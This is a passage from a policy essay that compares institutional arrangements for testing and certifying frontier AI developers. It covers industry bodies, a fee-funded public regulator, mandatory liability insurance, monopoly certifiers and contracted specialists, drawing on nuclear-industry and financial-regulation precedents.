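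Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-style body in July 2026. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for testing at least 30 days before release, and the government could make testing compulsory once the tests had proved effective. The White House considered a similar plan, but work on a draft executive order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

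Under September's White House accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies have therefore accepted some of the tasks of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) without the supervisor or penalties that an SRO has. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) accepts that an SRO could be one part of AI regulation but argues that it should not replace the rest.

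#### Nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents

The American nuclear industry gives companies a stronger reason to watch each other. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other operators, inspect every plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps its reports confidential but tells chief executives how their plants compare. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less for plants with good grades.

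The operators also share the cost of a serious accident. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, each plant carries $500 million of private liability insurance. The operators themselves provide the next layer of cover, which Thomas mistakenly attributes to the government. If damage exceeds the private insurance, they must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor they own, whichever plant had the accident. With about 95 reactors, that adds roughly $15 billion.

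Safety improved after INPO began its work. The average plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules and operators had commercial reasons to avoid shutdowns.

Peer pressure also had limits. INPO had privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism carried more weight once the government had acted. Early in 1988 INPO sent the company's board a severe assessment, and the top two executives soon left.

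Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar proposal to make frontier developers share the cost of one another's catastrophes. If one developer caused $10 billion of damage and could pay only $4 billion, five others would each owe $1.2 billion. They would therefore have a strong reason to object to a reckless rival before an accident.

But nuclear operators in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies, so they lost few customers by showing a neighbour how to run a plant safely. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods. In reply, the proposal cites large American law firms, many of which have formed mutual insurers even though they compete. A law firm's mutual, however, doesn't need to examine anything as valuable as an unreleased frontier model. Staff who worked only for the shared body could inspect a developer without giving its rivals direct access.

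### A public regulator funded by fees

The government could also examine developers itself. This would be impractical in an industry with 1,000 companies, but with only six, a regulator could place a permanent team inside each one.

The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that government officials supervise AI developers directly from the start. Officials would test each developer's models and inspect its practices to check whether it followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Accredited private certifiers might later add to this work, but only the government could impose binding consequences. In an emergency that existing standards didn't cover, officials could intervene, subject to prompt court review.

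Developers could fund the regulator through fees. Suppose it had 15 people at each of six developers and 30 more to build tests and manage the work. At $500,000 per person, these 120 staff would cost $60 million a year, or $10 million per developer. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million per person, each developer would pay $20 million a year, about 0.6% of the lowest yearly AI spending in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

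Other American regulators already work roughly this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating power plant and recovers most of its budget from the industry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges the banks it supervises and keeps examiners inside the largest ones. Supervising six AI developers would also take far fewer people than the aviation regulator would need to take back the work it delegates.

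A public regulator has no clients to lose, so pressure to improve would have to come from Congress, the courts and outside checks. For example, another country's institute could repeat some of its tests, or an independent group could give it a model with a planted flaw to see whether it finds the flaw. These checks wouldn't threaten the regulator's survival, but competition wouldn't necessarily threaten a bad certifier's survival either, if developers preferred it because it was lenient.

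#### Expertise, pay and speed

Recruitment is the hardest problem. Thomas's benchmark for a good AI engineer is about $1 million, which he says Congress doesn't let civil servants earn. The main US civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000. The Comptroller's office is a partial exception because it sets its own pay and charges the industry, but its salaries are still far below what AI developers pay.

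Political control makes recruitment harder. Kahn reports that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice because he had worked for Anthropic. If the government rejects people who have worked for a leading developer, it excludes many of those who understand frontier models best. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so creating one would offer less protection from political control than it once did.

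A regulator that pays less than AI developers could hire a few experts to direct the work and contract out the rest to private specialists. Some people would also accept lower pay for access to every leading model and the chance to influence policy. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have recruited researchers even though developers pay more.

The objection that government is too slow is less convincing. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, relay the criticism that such action is less transparent and accountable than ordinary regulation. The government was fast enough but lacked a suitable law. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency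 that would also deal with competition and data protection. The broader job could make the agency more useful to the public but might leave fewer people for frontier testing.

Some senators have considered a narrower version. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test companies' products. President Trump suggested existing powers were adequate, so even a bill that passed Congress might not have become law.

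### Mandatory liability insurance

AI Frontiers argues that the government should make developers buy liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own certifiers. A certifier that approves a dangerous model may lose its reputation or licence, but an insurer would also have to pay for the damage. Insurers would therefore have a financial reason to inspect developers, charge more for riskier behaviour and refuse to cover the worst.

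American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect power plants, and it bases premiums partly on what they find. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI underwriting company, uses nuclear insurance as one model for frontier AI.

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each policy would cover at least about $2 billion. He would also ban "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a large developer could otherwise satisfy the law by insuring itself.

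#### Six policyholders and no record of losses

Insurance normally works by spreading many similar risks. Suppose each of six developers has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss. The average loss is $120 million a year, so an annual premium of $20 million per developer would cover it in the long run. But there would be no claim in about 94% of years, and a single claim would equal almost 17 years of premiums from all six developers. The insurer would need a lot of other capital from the beginning.

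The insurer would also learn very slowly whether its prices were right. If the true risk were 1%, the six developers would have a 55% chance of going ten years without a loss. If it were 2%, they would still have a 30% chance. After ten years without a loss, the insurer would therefore have little evidence about whether it was charging half as much as it should. AI would also change so much in that time that the early record might be useless.

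Insurers already seem wary. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few would offer developers cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

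To solve this, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, he would have the government force insurance companies to create a joint pool. Either would almost certainly be a monopoly. Trout sees that as an advantage, because an insurer that covers the whole industry benefits from any research that makes accidents less likely. If insurers compete, one can pay for research that makes a client safer and then lose that client to a cheaper rival.

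But a mutual changes the original argument for insurance, because much of the capital at risk would belong to the developers rather than to an outside insurer. If six members shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay about $333 million. Members would therefore have a reason to watch each other, as nuclear operators do, but they would also control the organisation that judged them. A joint pool would be more independent, although Trout expects it to charge more and invest less in preventing losses.

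#### Catastrophes that no insurer could pay for

An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether an accident causes $2 billion or $2 trillion of damage. It would sensibly concentrate on whatever was most likely to produce a claim, which might be a cyberattack on a power grid. A pandemic could matter far more to the public but get less attention because it is much less likely.

Trout replies that a high enough limit would solve most of this problem, because developers and insurers probably wouldn't do much more to prevent an even larger loss. That is plausible where the same precaution, such as better security against model theft, prevents accidents of every size. The argument doesn't work if preventing a pandemic requires separate tests that do little to prevent ordinary claims.

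AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, which would add capital from outside the insurance industry. A developer would pay investors regularly while their money sat in a protected fund. If a specified disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of that money. They would therefore still need someone to tell them how risky the developer was.

The government could also provide the insurance. Trout (2024) proposes charging developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. A public body would then have to assess developers, and it would face the same recruitment problems as a public regulator. But it could charge a developer more without proving that the developer had broken a rule.

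#### Insurers need rules and good tests too

Insurance depends on clear liability law because, as Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, insurers can't price AI risks without knowing when a developer would have to pay. But if courts hold developers liable only when they fall below normal industry practice, a monopoly insurer may prefer to keep that practice undemanding. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

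Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. That market took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says it never developed a way to verify customers' security controls well enough to discipline their behaviour. Trout answers that an insurer can be useful without an exact price, because it can refuse cover until a customer adopts a particular precaution. Cyber insurers have done this with multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

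Thomas objects that insurers made careless companies adopt basic security measures that were already well known. A frontier certifier, however, has to discover what good practice is. Insurance could therefore strengthen the incentive to follow established safety measures, but it can't replace the people who develop and run the tests.

### A private monopoly or specialists under contract

The government could instead license a single private certifier to serve all developers. In the earlier worked example, serving all six developers would cost $18 million a year with one certifier and $30 million with three. The $12 million difference could pay for better tests. Strausz's model also suggests that a single certifier would have the most future income to lose by being dishonest.

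A certifier with no rival could charge too much, and the government would struggle to close it. Officials could set its fees and invite bids for the licence about every five years, so that organisations compete for the whole market instead of for individual clients. This would put pressure on the certifier only if another bidder could assemble the staff and tests to take over, and there might be no such bidder after one certifier had done all the frontier testing for five years.

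In a mixed system, the government would set the requirements, collect the fees and make the decisions. Private specialists would do much of the testing under contract, and developers wouldn't choose them. Organisations like METR and Apollo Research could take part without having to cover every danger, and the government would combine their findings. The government would also need its own experts to investigate dangers that no single specialist covered.

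Several American proposals contain parts of this system. The Cato Institute suggests a network of private bodies, each supervised by the federal agency with expertise in its subject. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would supervise one for cyber risks, and the health department one for biological risks. The government would still make any coercive decisions. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for independent audits before release and continuous testing by both government and independent experts.

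In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also propose that developers help pay for shared testing tools, but that no industry money go towards writing the standards. Any funding agreement would last several years and include access to internal models, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw its funding or the access.

Sharing costs could give the government a choice of specialists. In the earlier example, the six developers provided $6 million to cover fixed costs for each danger, which could support only one specialist because each had fixed costs of $4 million. If the public body took over $2 million worth of each specialist's security, computing and legal work, those fixed costs would fall to $2 million. The same $6 million could then support two specialists, with $2 million left over. The public body would have to recover its own costs, but it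 could buy one secure system for everyone to use.

Specialists would compete for government contracts, and officials could have one specialist repeat another's work. The main risk is that specialists would depend on a single buyer and might avoid embarrassing it. Splitting the contracts between agencies, as in the Cato Institute's proposal, would reduce this dependence, and so would work for foreign governments. Neither would fully protect a specialist if the White House wanted every agency to approve the same model.

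| Arrangement | Who pays | What replaces competition for clients | Main weakness | If it does poor work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised industry body | Developers, or a levy on computing | Pressure from rivals and the supervising agency | Members may agree on weak rules | The agency can write rules and enforce them itself |
| Public regulator | Developers, through fees | Congress, courts and outside checks | Low pay and political control | Congress or the president can change it |
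| Mandatory insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer's potential losses | Few policyholders and capped losses | It may fail after the disaster it should have prevented |
| Private monopoly certifier | Developers, at fees the government sets | Future income and bids for the licence | No ready replacement | The government must rebuild the service |
| Specialists under contract | Developers, through a levy | Bids for contracts and repeated tests | Dependence on one government | The government can replace one specialist at a time |

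The mixed system copes best with failure, because losing one specialist organisation wouldn't leave every developer unchecked. It also suits the small, specialised organisations that exist today. But its public body needs staff who can recognise poor work. If the government can't recruit them, a supervised industry body could probably hire testers more easily, although officials would then be less able to tell whether that body's rules were too weak.

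Insurance could be added to any of the other arrangements. For example, a developer might have to carry $500 million of cover while a public body or industry body tested its models. The insurer could use the test results to set premiums, and if it refused to cover a developer, officials would have reason to suspect a problem. The public body would still have to check for risks of disasters too large or too unlikely to affect the premium.
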